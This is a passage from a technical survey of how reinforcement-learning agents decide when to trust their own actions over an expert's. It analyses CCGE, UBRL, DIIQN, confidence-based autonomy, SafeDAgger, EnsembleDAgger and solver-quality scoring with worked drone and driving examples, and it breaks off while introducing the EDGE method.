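The critics' estimates vary more for the expert's command, as expected if the drone has often flown commands like its own and rarely any like the autopilot's. A designer could compare the two commands by their mean estimates, by the means plus one standard deviation (upper bounds), or by the means minus one standard deviation (lower bounds).

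| Rule | Expert's command | Agent's command | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 9 | 10 | Agent's |
| Upper bounds | 12 | 11 | Expert's |
| Lower bounds | 6 | 9 | Agent's |

All three rows have the same drone, state and critics, so the way uncertainty is treated can by itself determine whether the agent or the expert is trusted.

Each rule has a reasonable use. The Q-filter compares plain values, as in the first row. Upper bounds give an action credit for how good it might turn out to be, which suits a learner that can try the action and find out. Lower bounds suit a designer who wants to avoid relying on guesses, as in Price and Boutilier's confidence test.

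In a query-only comparison, however, the expert's action usually has less data. Upper bounds then tend to favour the expert, while lower bounds tend to favour the agent. A cautious rule that compares lower bounds can therefore produce high trust in the agent just because nobody has tried the expert's action. In the example, the agent leads by 1 on the means and by 3 on the lower bounds, and the extra 2 comes entirely from uncertainty about the autopilot's command.

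### Critic Confidence Guided Exploration

The algorithm of Tai and colleagues, Critic Confidence Guided Exploration (CCGE), uses upper bounds. It adds an uncertainty estimate $\mathcal{E}$ to the value of each action and then divides the difference between the two upper bounds by the critic's plain value $Q$, with no uncertainty added:

$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \mathcal{E}(s,a), \qquad k = \frac{U(s,a^E) - U(s,a)}{Q}$$

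The result, $k$, is the expert's possible lead as a fraction of the value at stake. CCGE prefers the expert if $k$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the *confidence scale*. This acts as a margin that grows with the values, so a new margin doesn't have to be chosen for every scale of reward.

Tai and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ worked well on most tasks and that values near 0.1 could help where rewards were hard to find. They used 0.1 for the quadrotor. With the three critics above, the upper bounds differ by 1 and the plain values are 9 and 10, so $k$ is about 0.1. At $\lambda = 1$, the agent would keep control even though the expert has the higher upper bound, because the expert would need a lead as large as the whole value to take over. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $k$ is about equal to $\lambda$, so a small change in the critics' estimates could reverse the decision.

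CCGE uses $k$ twice. While the agent collects experience, the expert's action replaces the agent's if $k \geq \lambda$. When the actor trains on stored steps, it learns to copy the expert's action in states where $k \geq \lambda$ and follows ordinary reinforcement learning in the others. Only the second use is a query-only comparison, because it needs the expert's action just as a target to copy. The first use executes the expert's action, which provides evidence to correct overly optimistic estimates. If an uncertain action turns out badly, the critic learns from the result and the upper bound falls. If the expert never acts, the upper bound for its action can stay too high until the agent's own actions come close enough to test it.

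#### Two measures of uncertainty

Tai and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{E}$ in two ways. In the *implicit* version, several critics rate the action, and the lowest rating serves as $Q$ and the variance of the ratings as $\mathcal{E}$. The three critics above would give the expert's command 6 + 9 = 15 and the agent's 9 + 1 = 10, so the expert leads by 5.

Variance, however, is the square of the standard deviation, so it does not change in proportion to the rewards. If the engineers divided all rewards by ten, the task would be the same and the ratings would shrink by a factor of ten, but the variances would shrink by a factor of a hundred. The expert's command would then get 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69 and the agent's 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91. The agent's command would score higher only because the engineers had changed the units. Dividing by $Q$ doesn't correct this, but using the standard deviation instead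 of the variance would.

The *explicit* version builds on the temporal-difference error. A single such error is a poor guide, since the target may be wrong too. The critic therefore has a second output, which learns to predict the accumulated error over the rest of the episode. Its target is

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = \sqrt{\delta + \gamma\,\mathcal{E}(s',a')^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the squared temporal-difference error. If the error at this step is 0.8 and the uncertainty at the next step is 2, the target is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.99 \times 4}$, or about 2.1. The square root returns the sum to the same units as the values, and Tai and colleagues also found that it made training more stable.

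Ideally, $\delta$ would be the square of the average error over all the outcomes that could follow the action. In practice the algorithm computes it from one outcome at a time, and Tai and colleagues note that this inflates the estimates. In gusty air, the same command leads to a different next state each time, so even a perfect critic would have large errors, and $\delta$ would include uncertainty that further training can't remove.

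The estimated uncertainty can also be too low. In a separate experiment, Tai and colleagues recorded the explicit measure while a standard algorithm learned four simple tasks. In one, an underpowered car has to get to the top of a hill, and the estimated uncertainty jumped when the car first reached the top. Before that, every attempt had brought the same penalties, which a critic can learn to predict quite well. In a pole-balancing task, the average uncertainty started low, rose, and then fell as performance improved. A low reading can therefore mean either that the critic has learned the task or that it hasn't yet encountered the parts it would predict poorly.

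The network has no temporal-difference error to learn from when an action is never executed. It still outputs an uncertainty for the autopilot's command, but that uncertainty is as much an extrapolation as the value estimate whose reliability it is supposed to indicate.

#### When values are negative

Dividing by $Q$ causes a different problem when $Q$ is negative. Suppose the critic rates the agent's command at −8 and the expert's at −12, with the same uncertainty for both. The expert's upper bound is 4 lower, but dividing −4 by a negative number gives a positive $k$, either 0.5 or 0.33 depending on which value is the divisor. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the expert takes over because its command is rated lower. If the expert's command is rated higher, $k$ is negative and the agent keeps control. When $Q$ is close to zero, $k$ can become an extremely large positive or negative number.

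Negative values are not unusual. In the quadrotor task, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and most flights early in training never reach a waypoint, which gives them a discounted return of about −10. Tai and colleagues do not discuss negative values, though their code may well guard against them, for instance by dividing by the absolute value. CCGE did well on the quadrotor task, so either it had some such protection or the reversed decisions did little harm. They built CCGE on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for randomness to its values, and that bonus may have kept some of them above zero.

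#### Good and bad experts

Tai and colleagues compared CCGE with plain SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 50 runs per configuration. The clearest gain was in Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. SAC first learned to stand still, scoring about 1,000, and took about 300,000 more steps to learn a stable walk. With an expert that mostly walked and scored 2,100, CCGE learned to walk in about 15 per cent of the steps SAC needed.

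A second expert in Ant was stuck in a poor routine. CCGE kept returning to this expert when uncertain and learned slightly more slowly than SAC, though it broke out of the routine at about the same time as SAC. In HalfCheetah, a running task, CCGE did better than SAC with one expert and worse with another. The comparison with the critic's ratings therefore limited the harm from a bad expert but did not prevent it.

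They also tried an expert that improves along with the agent. Whenever the agent outperformed the expert in evaluation, its current policy became the new expert. To their surprise, this brought no meaningful improvement.

The choice between the implicit and explicit measures mattered far less than the choice of expert. The implicit measure did slightly better in two tasks and worse in Ant. This does not contradict the example with the three critics, because the experiment used both measures with the same optimistic rule and did not test one that counts uncertainty against an action.

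### A vote among critics

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), which uses a conventional driving policy as the baseline. The learned policy may drive only if it is likely to do better than the baseline in the current state.

To estimate that likelihood, they train an ensemble on resampled data:

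1. From the recorded trajectories, the algorithm draws a new dataset of the same size at random. It puts each trajectory back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. It repeats this once for each critic.
3. Each critic starts from different random weights and trains only on its own dataset.
4. In a new state, every critic rates both the learned policy's action and the baseline's.

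The share of critics that rate the learned action higher is the estimated probability that the learned policy beats the baseline:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[Q_i(s,a) > Q_i(s,a^E)\right]$$

The resampling shows how much the ratings depend on which trajectories happened to be in the data. The critics should converge on similar values where training has been thorough and disagree elsewhere, because there their ratings still reflect their random starting points.

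In the drone example, two of the three critics rate the agent's command higher, which gives a probability of 0.67. The agent would act if the engineers had set the threshold at 0.5, but the expert would act if they had set it at 0.9. The method compares each critic's two ratings with each other, so an error that raises both by the same amount does not change which is higher. Comparing separate upper or lower bounds lacks this advantage, because errors that the two ratings share still widen both ranges.

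A vote does not reflect how far apart each critic rates the two actions. Suppose nine of ten critics rate the learned action 0.1 higher than the baseline's and the tenth rates it 20 lower. The vote is 0.9, but the average value gap is about −1.9. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require the average gap to be at least zero. The vote guards against the opposite case, in which one critic's large positive gap outweighs nine small negative ones. A third condition uses a count of the training data to keep the learned policy from driving in states where data are extremely sparse. If any condition fails, the baseline drives.

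This third condition is useful because resampling cannot add experience that the original data lack. If no trajectory contains a swerving cyclist, none of the resampled datasets does either, and all the critics may make the same mistake. Random starting weights may produce different estimates in such a case, but the critics share a structure and training method, so they can still agree and be wrong. A vote of 0.9 means that nine in ten critics rate the learned action as better, which does not by itself mean that it is better nine times in ten.

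The vote also doesn't account for the expert continuing to drive. Zhou and colleagues define the probability by comparing the learned action, followed by the learned policy, with the baseline's action, followed by the baseline. But in the vote, the same critic rates both actions, and it has only learned their values when the learned policy takes over afterwards. At the fork, the road is worth 4 and the bridge is worth 10 if the expert drives, so under the definition the expert should drive. The bridge is worth −5 if the agent drives, and the vote uses that value, so the agent is chosen instead.

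This doesn't matter if the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline from the next state onwards, because the vote is then the stricter test. It can matter for a poorly trained policy, which is when the car most needs protection.

Zhou and colleagues tested UBRL on left turns across oncoming traffic, using policies trained on different amounts of data. They report that UBRL outperformed the baseline even when the learned policy was poorly trained, and that it improved with more data. They call this a guarantee, but it can hold only to the extent that the critics' estimates are accurate.

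CCGE and UBRL both tend to hand control to the expert when the critics' estimates for the expert's action are uncertain. In CCGE, uncertainty raises the estimate of how good that action could be, so the learner tries the action to test it. In UBRL, uncertainty is a reason to keep the driving policy that engineers already accept.

### When the expert's action has to be inferred

All these rules assume that the expert's action is known. The Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network (DIIQN), the method in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, has only recordings of the states the expert visited. It has to infer the expert's actions from them, and its trust signal has to account for possible errors in that inference.

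The agent starts with a random guess at the expert's action in each recorded transition. Whenever the agent moves from one state to another, it measures the distance between its own transition and each of the expert's. If the match is closer than the best so far, the agent's action becomes the new guess, and the distance becomes the guess's error. A drone that rolls right and ends up almost exactly where the recorded drone did would infer that the expert rolled right.

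For each pair of agent and expert transitions, DIIQN then calculates three numbers between 0 and 1.

The first is a smoothed value gap, in which $s^E$ is the recorded expert state, $a^E$ the inferred expert action and $a$ the agent's action:

$$\Delta = \sigma\left(\beta\left[Q(s^E,a^E) - Q(s^E,a)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1, giving 0.5 when the two values are equal. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply that number changes with the gap. A very large $\beta$ would make the curve something like the Q-filter's hard switch.

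The second number is a measure of trust in the critic. DIIQN counts how often training has used the expert state or selected it as a close match, up to a maximum $c_{max}$:

$$w = \frac{\log(1+\min(c,c_{max}))}{\log(1+c_{max})}$$

The logarithm makes $w$ rise quickly. In the main experiments, $c_{max}$ was 150,000, and $w$ passes 0.58 after 1,000 updates. The counter goes up with each update whether or not the data is new, so replaying one old flight a thousand times raises $w$ as much as training on a thousand new ones.

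The third number, $\epsilon$, is the reliability of the inferred action. It is 1 when the two transitions match exactly and falls to 0 as the error approaches the largest possible distance.

DIIQN multiplies the first two and uses the third as a ceiling:

$$\Phi = \min(\Delta \cdot w,\ \epsilon)$$

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 to the expert's inferred action and 10 to the agent's, with $\beta = 1$, $w = 0.58$ and $\epsilon = 0.9$. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.27 and $\Phi$ about 0.16. If the expert's action had a value of 12 instead, $\Phi$ would be about 0.51. If the inferred action were a poor match, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, $\Phi$ could not exceed 0.3, however high the action's value.

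The algorithm trains the critic with two losses weighted by $\Phi$. The loss on the agent's own transition has weight $1-\Phi$, and the loss on the expert's transition has weight $\Phi$. The weighting is soft rather than a hard gate, so both losses usually contribute for each sample.

In learning by observation, the expert's recordings contain states but no rewards, so the expert's part of the published formula uses the reward the agent received for its own action in the similar state. If the agent hit a target while the expert was only moving into a better position, the expert's action still gets credit for the hit. The critic can therefore learn from this update that the expert reached a better next state, but not that the expert's immediate reward was higher or lower than the agent's.

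#### What DIIQN achieved

The experiments used five small games modelled on Atari classics, with data from several deliberately mediocre experts and ten runs per method. In four games, DIIQN's returns were 24 to 130 per cent higher than those of DQN, the standard algorithm it extends. In the fifth, Freeway, DQN could learn to play well on its own, and the two did about equally well. On three of the games, DIIQN went well past the expert's level, while three methods that imitate from observations alone reached it at best.

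Further tests on one game, Space Invaders, where the expert scored 95, show how much depends on the data behind the signal:

| Setting varied | Final score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 expert transitions | 115 |
| 30,000 expert transitions | 170 |
| 100,000 expert transitions | 186 |
| Expert state at least 85 per cent similar | 126 |
| Expert state at least 97 per cent similar | 186 |

The similarity requirement sets how close a recorded state must be to the agent's to allow a comparison. In Space Invaders, a single pixel can mark the player's position, so two states that look almost identical may require different actions. Loosening the requirement gave the agent more comparisons of lower quality.

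Lowering $c_{max}$ to 100,000, so that the algorithm relied on the critic earlier, raised the final score slightly but made the results vary much more between runs. An earlier version of the method used either the agent's loss or the expert's. After the switch to a weighted mixture of the two, repeats of two maze experiments varied far less between runs. This is evidence for smooth weights over hard gates, though the newer version may have differed in other ways too. These tests did not remove the three parts one at a time, so they do not show how much each contributes.

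During training on Space Invaders, $\Phi$ rose steeply for the first 1.5 million steps, stayed level for about a million, and then fell almost to zero over the last 2.5 million. The paper interprets the decline as the agent recognising that it had outgrown the expert, which is plausible because the agent ended up with a much higher score. But the paper also advises users to tune the method until they see a similar curve, so a curve of this shape is weak evidence that the agent judged itself correctly.

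#### What a low weight means

$\Phi$ measures the expert's influence, but $1-\Phi$ is a poor measure of trust in the agent. At the start of training, the counter and $w$ are both zero, so $1-\Phi$ is 1, which would mean complete trust in an agent that has learned nothing. Giving the expert no influence at this stage makes sense as a training rule, because an agent with an untrained critic has no basis for judging the expert and can at least learn from rewards it actually received. In CCGE, by contrast, ignorance about the expert's action is a reason to follow it.

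As a self-assessment, though, $\Phi$ is ambiguous. A low value can mean that the agent's action is better, that the critic has barely trained near this state, or that the algorithm has no good estimate of the expert's action. An operator deciding whether to let the drone fly on would need to see $\Delta$, $w$ and $\epsilon$ separately, because only a better action is a reason to rely on the drone.

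## Can trust be learned without a critic?

All the trust signals so far depend on a critic, which has to estimate the value of at least one action that nobody took. An agent can avoid this estimate by comparing actions instead of values. Because the expert's action is recorded, the agent can check whether its own proposal matches it, or learn to predict whether it will. Neither requires rewards or a guess about what would have happened next. But both measure agreement with the expert, which may differ from how good the agent's action is.

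### Counting matches

The apprentice program of Costa and Botelho, which checks its own proposals against an expert's actions, has one of the simplest signals of this kind. The program gives each proposal a *reliability* between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the situation resembles one in its memory. The apprentice's confidence rises by this amount if the proposal matches the expert's action and falls by the same amount if it doesn't.

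Suppose the confidence is 12. The apprentice proposes an action with a reliability of 0.9, the expert takes the same action, and the confidence rises to 12.9. In the next situation, the apprentice proposes an action with a reliability of 0.8, but the expert does something else, so the confidence falls to 12.1. A wrong proposal lowers the confidence more when the situation looked familiar than when it looked strange.

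The result is a running score, not a probability. In one experiment, the apprentice did best when it started acting once its score passed 15 and went back to observing once the score fell below 10. If every proposal has a reliability of 0.8, an apprentice that matches the expert nine times in ten gains an average of 0.64 per observation and reaches 15 from 0 after about 23 observations. An apprentice that matches only six times in ten gains 0.16 and needs about 94. Both then have the same confidence, although the second is wrong four times as often.

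The score also covers all situations at once, so many easy matches can hide a failure in a rare, difficult situation. Costa and Botelho partly guarded against this by sending the apprentice back to observing if its actions fail in several unfamiliar situations in a row.

In a test of the method, a virtual hand had to show numbers in sign language. When the apprentice received the same sequence of numbers as the experts it had watched, all its actions were appropriate. With different sequences, about 93 per cent were appropriate, though this varied considerably over the 100 runs. The apprentice had passed its confidence threshold in both cases.

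Once the apprentice starts to act, it no longer has an expert's action to compare with its own. Its confidence then falls only if something prevents it from carrying out an action properly. Costa and Botelho acknowledge that an action can run smoothly and still be the wrong one. Their design can accept corrections from a teacher, but they did not use any in the experiments.

### Asking for a demonstration

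A more useful signal would show in which situations the agent needs help. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes an agent that learns from a human teacher and decides at each step whether to act or ask for help. Its policy is a classifier that assigns each state one of the available actions and returns a confidence score for that choice.

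The agent acts on its own only if the state passes two tests:

1. The distance to the nearest state that the teacher has demonstrated must be below a threshold. Chernova and Veloso set this threshold at three times the average distance between each demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour.
2. The classifier's confidence must be above a threshold. To set it, the algorithm withholds some of the demonstrations from training, has the classifier predict the teacher's actions in them, and averages the confidence scores of its mistakes.

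If the classifier made three mistakes with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the threshold would be 0.6. The threshold filters out only some errors, since the mistake with a score of 0.7 would still pass. The algorithm calculates a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, because a score that is safe for one choice may be too low for another. The scores need not be probabilities, and with one type of classifier, a threshold was 335.

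The distance test is necessary because a classifier can be very confident about states unlike any it was trained on. If the demonstrated states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident about states in the empty centre.

When the agent asks for help, it waits for the teacher to choose an action, then carries out that action and adds it to its training data. The teacher can also step in after a mistake and show what the agent should have done. Chernova and Veloso call this corrective demonstration, and they call the combination of requests and corrections confidence-based autonomy.

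The test used a simulated car that travelled at a fixed 60 miles per hour among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. The final collision rate is the share of time steps in which the car was touching another car.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without seeing the agent's confidence | 1,300 | 2.7% |
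| Agent, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent, with several calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only to correct mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Agent and teacher (confidence-based autonomy) | 703 | 0% |

The confidence signal made teaching more efficient. The agent with calculated thresholds needed less than half as many demonstrations as the teacher thought necessary. But it still hit other cars after it stopped asking for help, usually touching a car's bumper because it changed lanes too close to it. The agent was confident in these states but chose the wrong action, and only the teacher's corrections removed the collisions.

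The signal also produced false alarms. Confidence-based autonomy used about 150 more demonstrations than corrections alone, and Chernova and Veloso attribute the extra demonstrations to states in which the agent would have acted correctly anyway. But the car had 188 collisions during training, compared with 278 with corrections alone.

The differences between the first three collision rates are less informative than they look because each test lasted only 1,000 time steps. Rates of 1.9 and 2.7 per cent are therefore 19 and 27 steps, and a single bump can last several steps. The study also had only one teacher, who was one of the two researchers.

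### Predicting disagreement

Chernova and Veloso's agent estimates how sure it is of an action and obtains the teacher's action only if it isn't sure enough. SafeDAgger, an extension of the imitation method DAgger, instead trains a separate program to predict whether the agent's action would differ from the expert's (Zhang and Cho, 2016, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

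Their learner steers a simulated racing car from camera images. The expert is a set of hand-written driving rules with access to the exact positions of all the cars. For each training state, the algorithm compares the learner's steering command $a$ with the expert's $a^E$ and creates a label:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (a - a^E)^2 \leq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Steering commands range from −1 to 1, and Zhang and Cho set $\tau$ to 0.0025, so the learner's and expert's commands may differ by at most 0.05. If the learner steers at 0.10, the label is 1 (safe) when the expert steers at 0.13 and 0 (unsafe) when the expert steers at 0.20. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that roughly a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe.

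A second network, which they call the safety policy, then learns to predict the label from the image features that the driving network has already computed. If $p$ is its estimated probability that the label is 1, its loss for one example is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is 1, but 2.3 if it is 0. The loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and training on it pushes $p$ towards the true frequency of agreement.

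After training, the safety policy doesn't need the expert's action. A drone could carry this classifier without the expert autopilot and still get a trust signal for every state. But the classifier's predictions are about one version of the agent. If the agent's policy changes, the old labels no longer describe it, so SafeDAgger retrains the classifier after every round.

Zhang and Cho report that a learner trained only to copy recorded expert driving drove perfectly on three test tracks when the expert took over each time the classifier returned 0. The expert drove about 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner also drove perfectly. These results describe the whole system's driving, not the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy would be hard to interpret anyway, because 78 per cent of the initial examples were labelled safe,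 and a classifier that always returned 1 would be right on all of those.

SafeDAgger reduces expert queries by requesting labels only in states that its classifier marks as unsafe. If the classifier wrongly returns 1 (safe), the algorithm gets no expert label that could reveal the mistake. In a query-only setting with an automatic expert that is easy to query, engineers can avoid this by labelling every state, or at least a random sample of those classified as safe.

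### When several networks disagree

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several copies of the policy and use the disagreement between them as a second test. The members of this ensemble propose actions, unlike a critic ensemble, whose members rate them. The learner may act only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lVert \bar{a} - a^E \rVert^2 \leq \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_a^2 \leq \chi$$

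Here $\bar{a}$ is the average of the proposed actions and $\sigma_a^2$ their variance. Menda and colleagues call the two conditions the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule. An earlier version, *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), estimated the spread with a single network trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network.

The two rules were compared on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds set so that each let the learner act in the same share of possible states. The doubt rule let it act near states for which it had training data. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered regions, often dangerous ones, where its command happened to be close to the expert's. Such a coincidence does little harm if the expert is present at every step, because the two commands are nearly the same. But it is not evidence that the learner understands this part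 of the task, since the commands may be far apart in the next state.

On HalfCheetah, the running task from the CCGE experiments, the doubt rule also trained a better learner than the discrepancy rule did for the same loss of performance while the learner and expert shared control. Using both rules made shared control safer than using either alone, as expected from a stricter test, and in one configuration it also slightly improved the learner.

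### If the expert never takes over

In their original forms, these methods let the expert act at some point, so they are not query-only comparisons. Most of the signals can be kept if the expert's actions are only recorded:

| Method | When the expert acts | What remains if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Counting matches | While the apprentice observes | The score, if the expert can be queried in the agent's own states |
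| Confidence-based autonomy | When the agent asks for help | The confidence score and the teacher's answers |
| SafeDAgger | When the classifier returns 0 | The classifier and the labels for retraining it |
| EnsembleDAgger | When either test fails | Both measurements |

The agent loses the protection of the handover and may continue into states where the signal has never been tested. For the drone, a failed test would only produce a warning, a log entry or a stronger push to imitate.

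The expert must also be able to answer without being in control. *CubeDAgger* (2025), an extension of EnsembleDAgger, points out that the expert there supplies an action at every time step, so control can switch without waiting for a human to decide. An autopilot can do this easily, but people find it tiring, and Zhang and Cho cite evidence that people drive badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering. Their answers then make poor labels, and a comparison could penalize the agent for differing from a command that the person would never have given if they had been in control.

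### Comparing whole runs

An agent can also compare results without a learned critic, if it has a simulator. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, describe a framework in which an autonomous system rates itself on five factors, such as whether its model of the world is accurate and whether it has understood the user's goal. One factor, *solver quality*, rates the solver, the algorithm that computes the system's policy. They compare it to an athlete's ability, which can be high even when the athlete knows the current game is lost, or low when the athlete wrongly expects to win.

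The framework compares the system's own *candidate solver* with a *trusted solver*, which serves as the reference expert. The trusted solver could be a planner that needs more computing power than a robot can carry. It doesn't have to be optimal, and Israelsen and colleagues even allow it to be "abysmal", so a good score means only that the candidate does well relative to that reference.

In the fuller version, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, calculate the score as follows:

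1. Before deployment, the trusted solver computes policies for many training tasks. The engineers simulate each policy repeatedly and record the total rewards.
2. A *surrogate model*, here a pair of neural networks, learns to predict the mean and spread of these rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions in a road network.
3. For a new task, the system simulates its own policy and compares the resulting rewards with those the surrogate predicts for the trusted solver.

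The score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means the two solvers are about equally capable. Lower scores favour the trusted solver, and higher scores favour the candidate. The score depends on which solver has the higher mean reward, how much their reward distributions overlap, and how large the difference is relative to the rewards seen across the training tasks. The last factor keeps trivial differences from counting too much. If one solver reliably earns 1 and the other 2, their distributions hardly overlap, but the difference is negligible if rewards generally range from −1,000 to 1,000.

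Israelsen and colleagues evaluated the score on a delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination before a pursuer caught it. The solvers were versions of one planning algorithm that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted solver looked 9 moves ahead. Solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead scored about the same as it did, while those that looked 1 to 3 ahead scored much lower. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only those that looked 22 and 28 ahead came close. Solvers that looked 7 and 10 moves ahead did very badly on this larger network, so good performance on the small network did not carry over.

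Those two tests simulated the trusted planner directly. The test of the surrogate, which had learned from 341 random road networks, varied how reliably the vehicle went where the planner sent it. The trusted planner now looked 8 moves ahead. A planner that looked only one move ahead scored moderately below it when the vehicle followed directions a quarter of the time, and far below it when the vehicle followed them three quarters of the time. This makes sense because planning ahead helps little when the vehicle rarely follows the plan.

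The scores therefore changed in plausible directions, but comparing them with known outcomes on many new tasks would be a stronger test. If the surrogate underestimates the trusted solver on an unusual task, the candidate will look better than it is. Both sets of rewards also come from simulation, so a fault in the simulator can distort the comparison.

Like the performance difference lemma, solver quality compares two policies over whole runs, so it doesn't identify which actions in a run were good or bad. A drone could use it before take-off to decide whether to attempt a flight, but not to judge a single command during a gust.

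### The obstacle and the cliff

A signal that relies on the distance between actions can reject a safe action. For example, a car approaches an obstacle with plenty of room on both sides. The agent steers left at −0.5 and the expert steers right at 0.5. Both actions are safe, but the squared difference is 1, which is 400 times the SafeDAgger threshold, so the label is "unsafe". An apprentice that counts matches with the expert would also lose confidence, and would lose the most if the situation was familiar.

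Chernova and Veloso note that human teachers tend to choose arbitrarily between equally good options, so the training data contain both actions for nearly identical states. The classifier cannot predict which one the teacher will choose, so its confidence stays low. More demonstrations don't help, and the agent keeps asking for a decision that makes no difference. Chernova and Veloso had already built an extension that detects such conflicting demonstrations and represents the choice explicitly in the policy, so that either action is acceptable.

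The effect on an ensemble could be worse. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state. If the expert goes left (−0.5) half the time and right (0.5) half the time, networks trained to minimise squared error will tend towards the average, 0, which takes the agent straight into the obstacle. The networks may all agree on 0, and the doubt rule would then let the agent act. With a strict enough threshold, the discrepancy rule would stop it, because 0 is far from both of the expert's actions.

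If the expert can be queried again at each step, harmless disagreement is often brief. Once the car has moved some way to the left, the expert would probably pass on the left as well. A brief drop in agreement followed by a recovery may therefore indicate a different but acceptable choice, though it could also indicate a mistake that by luck did no harm.

In the other situation, the car drives along the edge of a cliff. The expert steers straight ahead at 0, and the agent steers at 0.04 towards the edge. The squared difference is 0.0016, so SafeDAgger would label the agent's command safe. The command would be safe in an open field, but here it may take a wheel over the edge before anyone can correct the steering.

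Menda and colleagues give a similar example with a wall, where the acceptable deviation shrinks as the vehicle gets closer. A single threshold is too strict far from the wall or too loose near it. Their doubt rule is meant to compensate. Experts usually avoid danger, so dangerous states should be rare in the training data, and the networks' predictions should differ there. But if the only road runs along the cliff, the expert drives it every day. The networks then have plenty of data and their predictions are close, so an error of 0.04 passes both tests. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for tasks where the expert must often pass close to danger.

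The solver-quality score handles the obstacle well because passing on either side earns the same reward. It would also detect the cliff if the simulator included it and the car often fell. But if the car fell in only one run in a hundred, the average reward, and therefore the score, might change little.

### When distance can stand in for value

The two cases differ in how quickly the value changes with the action. Suppose that in state $s$, changing the action by one unit can change its value by at most $L(s)$. Then

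$$\left|Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^E)\right| \leq L(s)\,\lVert a - a^E\rVert.$$

In an open field, $L(s)$ might be 10, so a steering difference of 0.04 could lower the value by at most 0.4. Next to the cliff, $L(s)$ might be 5,000, and the same difference could lower the value by up to 200. At the edge, the value may drop so abruptly that no finite $L(s)$ exists.

If $L(s)$ is small, the inequality guarantees that nearby actions have similar values, but distant actions can also have equal values, as when they pass the obstacle on opposite sides. A match with the expert is therefore better evidence for trusting the agent than a mismatch is for distrusting it, provided that small errors in that state change the value only slightly.

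$L(s)$ also depends on who acts afterwards. A small steering error does little harm if the expert corrects it at the next step, but it can do a lot if the agent repeats it. Comparing the agent's command with the expert's at every step offers some protection, because a competent expert steers back more strongly as the car drifts, so the distance between the two commands grows. This helps on a wide road, where the drift becomes visible before it does harm.

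The distance between the agent's action and the expert's is a usable substitute for value if the expert's action is close to the best one, if there is only one good way to act in each state, and if an error of a given size does about the same harm in every state. Holding a drone at a fixed height or keeping a car in the middle of a wide lane comes close to meeting these conditions, but choosing a route does not. If engineers know where the dangers are, they can also tighten the threshold there, for example by making it proportional to the distance from the cliff.

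A trust signal based on distance from the expert's action doesn't work if the agent is supposed to outperform the expert, because it penalizes an improvement as much as an error of the same size. In the aircraft task, the learner that had to stay close to the inadequate PID controller did far worse than those that could move away from it, yet this signal would have given that learner the highest trust.

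## What is lost if the expert's action is never executed?

Comparing the values of the two actions lets an agent surpass its expert, but the critic then needs evidence about both actions. An agent that only queries the expert loses the evidence that executing the expert's action would provide, and the chance to visit situations it might not reach alone.

Berthelot and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of ways to execute an expert's actions. They tested five expert-guided methods and a learner without an expert on four simulated tasks. Every method used the same base algorithm (SAC) and number of tuning trials, with 100 training runs per method on three tasks and 50 on the fourth. None of the five is query-only, but the results show how execution changes the data a critic learns from, and so help identify what a query-only agent lacks.

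### Five ways to let the expert act

*Imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning* (IBRL) comes from Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*. Besides executing whichever action the critic rates higher, IBRL uses the higher rating in the critic's learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max\left\{Q(s',a'),\ Q(s',a'^E)\right\}$$

Here $a'$ and $a'^E$ are the agent's and the expert's actions for the next state. In the original work, the expert was a network trained to imitate human demonstrations, while the benchmark used hand-designed controllers.

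*Jump-start* methods begin with the expert in control. The benchmark included a warm-start version and the gradual version described earlier. In the gradual version, the agent takes over sooner in each episode as training proceeds. In the warm-start version, the expert chooses every action for the first part of training and none after that.

*Residual control*, the bounded-correction method, involves the expert in every command, even after training.

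The fifth method, EDGE, is the benchmark's own. It first calculates a cautious rating from a critic ensemble, by taking the lowest rating and subtracting a multiple $\kappa$ of the spread:

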